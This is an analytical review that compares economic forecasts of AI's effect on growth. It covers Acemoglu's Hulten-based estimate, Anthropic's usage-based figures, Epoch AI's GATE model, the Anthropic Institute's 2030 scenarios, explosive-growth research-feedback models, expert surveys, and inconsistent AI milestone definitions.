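After firms have adopted AI for these tasks, productivity stays 0.62% higher, but growth returns to its old rate. The calculation leaves out investment. If firms add enough capital to keep pace with output, a TFP gain of 0.62% becomes a GDP gain of a little under 1%.

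### The same theorem, sixteen times apart

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's model Claude, applied Hulten's theorem in January 2026 and estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year. Adjusting for tasks at which Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job lowers the estimate to between 0.7 and 1.2. The middle of that range is about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

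Adhikari attributes the whole gap to the speedup per task. Both calculations cover 18 to 20% of wages, but the speedups were 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments Acemoglu used and 9 to 12 times in Anthropic's usage data.

The speedup is the largest part of the explanation, but Adhikari's comparison contains two other differences. Anthropic doesn't cut the tasks to one in four, reasoning that people who use Claude for a task have already found it worthwhile. Anthropic also measures the gain by the logarithm of the speedup, while Acemoglu uses the fraction of time saved. The two measures are close for small gains. If a task falls from 60 minutes to 44, the fraction saved is 0.27 and the logarithm is 0.31. For a tenfold speedup, the fraction is 0.9 and the logarithm is 2.3.

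| Change to Acemoglu's calculation | Multiplies the result by |
|---|---|
| Time saved of 90% instead of 27% | 3.3 |
| Logarithm of the speedup instead of time saved | 2.6 |
| No filter for tasks worth giving to AI | 4 |
| All three | about 34 |

Anthropic's unadjusted figure is about 30 times Acemoglu's, so these changes roughly account for the gap. The factors are approximate because the rounded inputs give totals that are too high for both Anthropic and Acemoglu.

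Neither speedup is a good measure of what AI does across the economy. The experiments probably understate the effect because they used models from 2022 and 2023, which are now far behind. Anthropic's figure probably overstates it, because people choose to use Claude where they expect it to help, and Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without it. The result also depends heavily on Anthropic's decision to count only tasks it observed at least 200 times. Without that rule, the gain would be around 5 points a year. Adhikari thinks the truth lies between the two estimates and that finding it would take a large randomized study of current models.

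### GATE, in which growth pays for more AI

Acemoglu and Anthropic both take the amount of AI as given, whereas Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, set out in *GATE* (2025), calculates it. In this model, investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The first equation gives f, the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C_T − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

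C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, adjusted for extra compute used when the AI is running. The share of tasks automated rises from a small value f₀ at C_start to 100% at C_full, and each tenfold increase in C_T between those points automates the same number of tasks. If C_full is 10,000 times C_start, which was Davidson's best guess for a similar gap in the full takeoff model, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at C_start.

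Compute also runs the AI. GATE divides the compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person, and the answer is the number of "digital workers" on that task, N_i. These join the human workers, L_i, in the equation for output:

Y = A × [ ∫₀ᶠ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di + ∫ᶠ¹ L_i^ρ di ]^((1−α−μ)/ρ) × K^α × F^μ

The first integral covers the tasks AI can do and the second covers the rest. K is ordinary capital and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A, the general level of technology, stays constant, so AI raises output in GATE only by adding labour. Two more equations close the loop:

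Y = consumption + spending on chips + hardware research + software research + other investment

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

C is the stock of effective compute, S is software efficiency, H is the computation a dollar of new hardware buys, and I is investment in new hardware minus the extra costs of expanding quickly. Better software increases the effective compute of chips already installed, whereas better hardware only affects new chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate δ of about 30% a year. Research raises H and S, with diminishing returns and up to a limit.

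The parameter ρ controls how much the remaining human tasks limit output. GATE's default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and below 1 the tasks are complements. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and all the workers moved to the other 70%, the output equation implies that the economy's total labour input would rise only about 2.5-fold. If workers couldn't move, it would rise 1.7-fold. With free movement, it would rise 5.8-fold if 50% of tasks were automated and nearly 350-fold if 90% were.

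Automating a fixed share of tasks gives a limited gain, however cheap the automation is. Growth stays high only while the automated share keeps rising, and the gains get larger as that share nears 100%.

### GATE's growth results and its critics

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that on the default settings, annual growth in world output can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, their threshold for "explosive", requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70% of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

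They then added three assumptions that slow growth, all at once: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which reduces investment; investors are unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks; and people cannot move between tasks. Even so, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho left these bottlenecks out of the default settings, partly because a modeller who keeps adding them until the growth rate looks reasonable is choosing the result. They conclude that no one is justified in being highly confident that explosive growth will happen or that it can't.

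The investment results are harder to accept than the growth results. In GATE, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was $500 billion. The brake on research barely changed the GATE figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowered it only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investors spend so much less, including expected regulation and the cost of automating physical work, but can't say which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but it is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something important. The growth figures depend on this spending, so they would probably be much lower if GATE had to follow actual investment.

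Investment in GATE is so high partly because the model has no separate firms or investors. An imaginary planner divides all output to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub accepts this as a starting point but asks for "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies and other forces that push actual investment away from the planner's choice. GATE has one wedge, the brake on research, which can only reduce investment. Golub notes that companies may also invest too much, because others bear some of AI's risks and because some markets reward the first company to succeed.

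Golub recommends publication and praises the treatment of hardware and software. His most serious criticism is that ρ never changes. An AI that does routine work for an experienced employee makes that employee more valuable, but a later AI might do or supervise that employee's job. Golub suspects many of GATE's qualitative results would no longer hold if people and AI can shift from complements to substitutes in this way.

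Golub also discusses two of GATE's simplifications. The model includes no new tasks for people to do as AI takes over the old ones. It also assumes that a larger AI needs less computing power to do a difficult task, although the largest models usually cost the most per token (the unit of text they process). Golub asks for an explicit argument that larger models use few enough tokens to offset their higher price.

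### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which returns to treating AI progress as an assumption. Each of its three scenarios sets a path for AI's abilities and use until 2030, and the model calculates the effects on the US economy. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

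The core of the calculation is Hulten's theorem again:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share × tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × gain per task

In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity. The exact solution is 2.9%. The modest scenario's inputs give 0.7%, close to Acemoglu's figure. The table shows the position at the start of 2030.

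| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35× | 1.57× | 2.2× |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results* | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
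| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment of cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automation increases the capital stock. When a machine takes over a task, all that firms paid for that work goes to capital, however small the cost saving. This raises the return on capital, so people supply more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than without AI.

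Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, so a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3%. There is little evidence for this number, and the results depend heavily on it. In the extreme scenario, with an elasticity of 1, GDP is 21% higher than on the path without AI and the average wage is 9% lower. With unlimited capital at the old rental price, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher.

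The model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When AI makes a task cheaper, demand for it rises, but not by enough to keep everyone who does it employed there, so some workers have to leave. The model puts 62% of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI affects directly, and the rest in jobs such as construction.

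Two frictions slow workers' movement between the groups. Displaced workers who search outside their old group find jobs less easily than workers already in the new group, and this disadvantage is greater in the larger scenarios. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, each year closing half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed.

In the extreme scenario, these frictions mostly determine who is harmed and whether the harm comes through lower wages or unemployment. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages were very sticky, they would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. GDP would differ much less between the two cases, at 37% above the no-AI path in the first and 29% above it in the second.

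Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI. They turned the answers into model inputs and ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 10%. The equations were the same for everyone, so all of that spread came from the inputs.

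By construction, the model cannot produce explosive growth. AI speeds up research only because a larger economy has a larger research budget. If AI raises GDP by 5%, the research budget also rises by 5%, and TFP growth rises from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. New ideas also don't improve AI, because the scenario fixes its abilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The 15.4% growth rate in the extreme scenario comes from the assumed path of AI, and the model can't be used to judge whether AI could follow that path.

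### When automated research makes growth explosive

Anton Korinek is also a coauthor of a model in which research does feed back on itself. The simplest version of such a feedback loop uses Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress, with total research effort R in place of compute for experiments:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β again sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

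Past growth rates give an estimate of λ/β through the same long-run relation as before. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test. Under this test, if algorithms have improved faster than research effort on them has grown, the loop should produce explosive growth once AI does the research.

The test probably overstates how easily an explosion could happen. As Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Epoch AI separately notes that only so much research can go on in parallel.

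*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to a network of research sectors. Two kinds of feedback work against diminishing returns. Technological feedback occurs when research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns, so a sector whose own ratio is below 1 can still be part of explosive growth.

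In one simulation, AI automates all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years growth reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite growth. No economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is better read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. Bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration if automation advances fast enough.

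In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, AI does 30% of all the work in the economy without causing explosive growth, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' model, AI doing 5% of the work outside software research is enough to cause it.

"Explosive" also has two meanings here. Potlogea and Ho use it to mean growth above 30% a year, while Davidson and colleagues use it to mean growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grew by a steady 35% a year would be explosive only under the first definition.

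### The structural choices that separate the results

| Model | Automation over time | Elasticity between tasks | Investment | Feedback from research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's calculation | one-off gain over ten years | not needed for small gains | left out | none |
| Korinek and colleagues | rises along an assumed path to 2030 | 0.5 | capital responds to its return | a larger economy funds more research, but AI doesn't improve as a result |
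| *GATE* | computed, and continues to 100% | about 0.6 by default | chosen by the planner | better chips and software, with ceilings; none on general TFP |
| Davidson and colleagues | assumed for research and other sectors | bottlenecks included | output pays for research | within and between sectors |

Substitution between tasks explains little of the difference between GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model, because the elasticities they use, 0.5 and 0.6, are nearly the same. The elasticity, which gets a lot of attention in arguments about explosive growth, matters more to whether either model's result is right. If it were 0.3, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise GATE's labour input 2.7-fold instead of 5.8-fold.

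The choice between a one-off gain and continuing automation matters more. Acemoglu's calculation stops after a small set of tasks, so it can't produce lasting growth, however large the speedup. The other models let AI take over more work each year, and two of them give growth rates in the same range for comparable amounts of automation. Growth is 15% in the extreme scenario, where AI can affect half of all tasks and does 30% of the work. In GATE, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks and all the model's frictions are included. Without those frictions, it is above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. The match is loose because one model covers the United States and the other the world, and because growth depends on how fast the automated share is rising as well as on the share itself.

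The two models differ much more in how the economy gets to that point. Korinek and colleagues assume a path of automation, while GATE's planner invests a quarter of world output to achieve it. Giving both models the same path would remove that difference and show how much of the gap in growth remains, but it would also disable GATE's investment loop, the part of the model that most needs testing. Feedback from research is even harder to standardize, because the Anthropic Institute's model has no equation through which better ideas could improve AI, and changing the inputs can't add one.

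## What partial comparisons of AI forecasts already exist?

Several groups have compared AI forecasts without running different models side by side. Some converted published forecasts to a common scale, and others gave people shared assumptions and asked them what would follow.

### Converting published forecasts to a common scale

Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, five from models and five from the judgement of individuals or groups. For each one, the reviewers listed the probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years in which the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Staff then weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted them. The figures date from around the end of 2022, so they are out of date. The table lists the five models.

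| Model | What it projects from | Chance by 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | computation needed to match the brain | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | AI research so far, seen as a run of failed attempts | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | how often the economy has moved to a faster kind of growth | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | share of the necessary discoveries already made | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
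| Whole brain emulation | progress in hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |

The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, and the average of the judgement-based forecasts had a median of 2045. Because the models differ so much, their average depends heavily on the weights. One staff member's weights give a 26% chance of arrival by 2050, and another's give 41%.

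Epoch AI reported the forecasts for the same dates, but they otherwise had little in common. The emulation model gives a date for simulating a human brain, which is different from transformative AI and not required for it. The forecasting team Samotsvety predicted when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Some forecasters had not published all the numbers the table needed, so Epoch AI fitted curves to fill the gaps. Holden Karnofsky, for example, had given a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two figures, which gives a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned that such values might misrepresent the forecaster's views, and the 24% figure probably does.

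Most of the judgement-based forecasts gave earlier dates than the models did. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters rejected the models' methods or accepted them but assumed different inputs. Rerunning the models with the forecasters' inputs might have shown which, but Epoch AI worked only from published results.

Economic forecasts are even harder to compare. Cunningham (2025), in the November draft *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen studies with a figure for each study's forecast of the extra annual growth from AI. The figures range from 0.07% for Acemoglu to 30% for GATE. The two highest, GATE's 30% and the 18% for a 2024 study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, are total growth rates rather than extra growth, and the column also mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP.

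Expressing every estimate per year can also make similar estimates look different when they cover different periods. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's method with almost the same inputs and finds a gain of about 1% over five years. Acemoglu's gain is 0.71% over ten years in Cunningham's table, slightly more than the 0.62% that Adhikari quotes. Per year, the IMF's figure is almost three times Acemoglu's, and the shorter period alone accounts for a factor of two.

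The fourteen studies are also not independent. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, partly based on Goldman Sachs's estimate, which the table lists separately. Several other studies in the table use Acemoglu's method. Any clustering of estimates at the low end is partly due to assumptions copied from one study to another.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies a similar set of forecasts to US GDP, adding 2% growth wherever a study gives only the extra growth from AI. This avoids confusing extra growth with total growth, but it means applying GATE's world growth rate to the United States. The article also puts the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections at 25-fold, apparently by dividing 18% a year by 0.71% over ten years. If both are expressed as extra growth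 per year, the difference is more than 200-fold.

### Asking experts about the same scenarios

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone for the same quantity over the same period. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and most of the 4,866 experts they contacted did not complete it. They had hoped to include many famous economists, but only two took part. The economists who completed the survey were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by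 experience and region.

Respondents gave forecasts for the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
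- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use such AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves. Part of the moderate scenario may already be close to being met. By November 2026, METR's 50% time horizon had reached about a working week, though a 50% success rate on tasks of that length is well short of "almost all".

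On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows median forecasts, first with each person's own expectations about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | GDP growth, 2025–29 | If rapid | GDP growth, 2045–49 | If rapid | Participation, 2050 | If rapid |
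|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist expected that even AI that outperforms people at most tasks would raise growth by less than one percentage point before 2030. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

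These forecasts are far below some of the models' results. Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. However, AI already does 30% of all work in that scenario, whereas the economists were free to assume much slower adoption. The survey doesn't show how far the economists' forecasts would be from the model's results if both were based on the same rate of adoption.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

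Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that Acemoglu and the people who expect explosive growth would mostly agree about the economy if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this claim using their survey and reached the opposite conclusion.

They combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into four parts. The calculation distinguishes only between the rapid scenario and everything else, because the survey didn't ask for a range of outcomes under the slow and moderate scenarios.

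| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what would happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for about fifty times as much variance in the GDP growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. Both are small next to the economists' own uncertainty, so we would still know little about growth even if we knew which scenario would occur.

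The tiny figures in the last row need some explanation, since the economists did disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Karger and colleagues' equations imply that

variance from disagreement about AI progress = (average forecast if rapid − average forecast otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities given to the rapid scenario

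For GDP growth in 2030, the gap in the brackets is about one percentage point. Because people expect rapid AI to change growth so little, their disagreement about how likely rapid AI is can't add much variance.

A larger gap can reverse the result. Karger and colleagues imagine one forecaster who gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, and another who gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect around 2% growth otherwise. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effect on growth accounts for 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect rapid AI to transform the economy, even if he is wrong about the economists in the survey.

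The survey's design also makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is:

- The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If two economists expect different progress between 2030 and 2050, their 2050 forecasts will differ, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. That may be one reason why disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6% of the variance in participation in 2030 but 39.7% in 2050.
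- Each scenario combines software and robots. Two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different machines. Karger and colleagues concede this but think it matters little, because the respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.
- Disagreement about whether the slow or the moderate scenario is more likely also counts as disagreement about effects. This one is minor. The median growth forecasts for 2030 in the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so correcting for it would move perhaps 1% of the total variance.

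None of this is likely to overturn a fifty-fold difference for 2030. A second panel, surveyed in February 2026, also supports the main finding. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but the panel's growth forecasts were about the same.

But the result does little to explain why GATE's forecasts differ from Acemoglu's. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year when they measured the spread, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. Most of the disputed growth rates in GATE are above that cap.

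### Starting a discussion from one assumption about AI

Another way to separate AI progress from its effects is to fix what AI can do and vary only how fast people adopt it. The IMF and the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) tried this with about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts at a workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe the workshop in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

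Everyone had to assume that AI would match human experts within five years, and that by the early 2030s it could do most cognitive and physical work. The organizers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies. They knew that it was much faster than the median economic forecast and chose it to prepare for unlikely events. They then wrote two scenarios for adoption:

- *Baseline diffusion.* Regulation, job protection, public resistance and poor infrastructure slow adoption. In 2027, investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections.
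- *Runaway diffusion.* Governments impose few limits, AI agents help to spread the technology, and robots build more robots.

The participants split into six groups, each with one scenario and a few subjects, such as trade or financial stability. In one session they discussed what would happen if policies stayed the same, and in the other how governments would respond.

They expected AI to raise output in both scenarios, and by more in the runaway one. They couldn't say whether prices would rise or fall, because automation increases supply while people who lose their jobs spend less. In the baseline scenario, they thought licensing rules and unions would protect older workers, leaving younger ones more exposed. In the runaway scenario, they worried that unemployed borrowers would default and damage banks. They also expected governments to lose revenue from taxes on wages just as more people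 needed support, and discussed taxing capital more and making benefits depend less on having a job.

Some of these conclusions were already in the instructions. In the runaway scenario, AI is displacing many jobs and a few large firms dominate the industry, so it is unsurprising that participants predicted job losses and concentrated market power. The points about prices and bank losses are more informative because the scenario didn't supply them. But Barhoumi and colleagues report no estimates of size, so we can't tell whether two participants who both expected "higher growth" meant 3% or 15%. Each group also considered only one scenario, so some of the differences between predictions for different scenarios may come from who was in which group.

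Economists had presented several growth models on the first day, including work by Basil Halperin with Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek. The second day's exercise consisted of discussion. The modellers could have used the same assumption about AI and the same two adoption paths to produce numbers to compare with the groups' answers, although somebody would first have had to quantify the descriptions of adoption.

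An earlier conference, Threshold 2030, brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston in October 2024. They wrote about the economy under three levels of AI capability, and some described unemployment of 40% at the highest level. They also made numerical forecasts, which mostly stayed close to existing trends. The two sets of answers are consistent because the forecasts reflected what participants expected to happen and didn't assume any of the scenarios. Five groups also drew diagrams of how AI might affect outcomes such as productivity and inequality. The diagrams could help a modeller decide what to include, but they are not runnable models.

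### What running the models would add

All of these comparisons use published numbers or people's judgements, and none involved rerunning rival models on shared inputs. The AI Futures Project came closest when it reported that Davidson's full takeoff model gives an earlier date with newer data, but that result doesn't show how another model would respond to the same update.

Surveys will still be useful if an exercise goes ahead, because economists can take account of politics, regulation and public resistance, which most of the models leave out. However, it is hard to tell from a survey why a forecast is high or low. An economist asked to make a new assumption about AI may also change several other beliefs without noticing or recording it. A modeller can change one input, hold the rest fixed and see how the result changes. The record of assumptions that Sarma and colleagues propose would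 help modellers choose which inputs to change.

Running the models would also better test whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics. Suppose one model predicts 3% growth and another predicts 20%, each using its own path of automation. The teams then exchange paths, and the first model's prediction rises to 9% while the second's falls to 5%.

| | Slower automation path | Faster automation path |
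|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 9% |
| Model B | 5% | 20% |

The models differ by only two percentage points on the slower path, where their equations hardly matter, but by eleven on the faster path, where the equations matter a great deal. The answer to Cunningham's question would then depend on how quickly automation happens. A table of published forecasts would not show this, because it would contain only the 3% and the 20%.

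## What should every model be asked to report?

Two teams can exchange automation paths, as in that example, only if they define automation the same way. Most teams currently don't, because each uses its own milestone. The table lists the main ones. The wording for the Automated Coder and TED-AI comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Grace, Stewart and colleagues defined the last two for the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

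| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | match the output of a leading company's programmers working without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| 99% automation (Kwa) | 99% of AI research tasks |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
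| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |

An AI that could do any desk job but couldn't repair a boiler would count as TED-AI but not as HLMI. The definitions also differ in how much compute the AI may use. An AI that coded brilliantly but needed half of the company's chips would not count as an AC, whereas Kwa sets no limit on compute.

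We can roughly convert some of these milestones into each other. In METR's eight-parameter model, built by Kwa, uplift equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The AI Futures Project puts the coding uplift of an AC between 20 and 32, which corresponds to an f of 95 to 97%. This conversion is rough because it treats coding as all of AI research. With the middle values of Kwa's parameters and progress at the pace of January 2026, going from 95% to 99% takes about 22 months, and going from 97% to 99% takes about 15. Two teams with the same equations and inputs could therefore publish dates more than a year apart because they report different milestones.

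### The survey with two medians

The HLMI and FAOL dates are much further apart than that. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median date was 2047 among the 1,714 who answered the question about tasks (HLMI) and 2116 among the 774 who answered the one about occupations (FAOL). But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap is not peculiar to the 2023 sample.

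The form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents named the year by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave its probability by fixed years. The first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the FAOL question, they had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some may also have had widespread adoption in mind, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in the RAND review, where they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as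 capability, so some respondents probably made it too.

People can misread a question when they translate a model's output into a named milestone such as "AGI". It would be safer for a convener to ask for quantities year by year and leave such terms out. Anyone can then apply a threshold to those figures and see how much the choice of threshold matters.

### Measures of capability

Most of the timeline models already calculate *effective compute*, though METR's trend is the main exception. Nobody can define effective compute without first choosing a measure of capability, because software efficiency means how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. Kwa notes that estimates of past algorithmic progress remain highly uncertain, and *GATE* adjusts for compute used while the AI is running. "A thousand times today's effective compute" therefore means different things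 in different models, and readers can't tell from it what the AI can do.

*Time horizon* is easier to understand, and the models from METR, Whitfill and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project can produce it, though Kwa's model and GATE can't. Kokotajlo points out in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that an AI can improve at some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon, because of how METR fits the curve. METR also tended to use more skilled people to time the longer tasks, so length and difficulty are partly mixed together. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on, so measurement will keep getting harder as horizons grow. If the horizon becomes infinite, as the AI Futures Project expects, it can't distinguish between later systems.

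*Uplift* is closer to what the timeline models are about, but the word has two meanings. A parallel uplift of 100 means AI helps as much as having 100 times as many programmers. A serial uplift of 100 means it helps as much as having each programmer work 100 times as fast, which is far more useful because extra people get in each other's way. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is about the square root of parallel uplift, so an AI with a parallel uplift of 100 has a serial uplift of about 10. Kwa's formula gives parallel uplift.

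Present estimates of uplift are poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for the AI Futures Project's August update, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months until uplift reaches 20 and the AC arrives, which would take 21 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, but lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.04 adds 23. Forecasters who use uplift therefore don't need a precise threshold, but they badly need better studies of how much AI helps programmers now.

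*The share of research tasks automated* is an output of Kwa's model and Davidson's full takeoff model, and the AI Futures Model has a version for coding. Nobody measures it directly, so Kwa's figure of 25 to 50% for January 2026 is a guess. The closest measurement is of freelance work, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human judges compared AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5, since followed by Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the test came out.

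The share of tasks automated also needs to be based on a fixed list of tasks. Otherwise, the share can fall while AI improves, if researchers respond to automation by creating new work for themselves. Small differences in the share can matter a lot near 100%. In Kwa's model, an increase from 99% to 99.9% raises uplift from 100 to 1,000.

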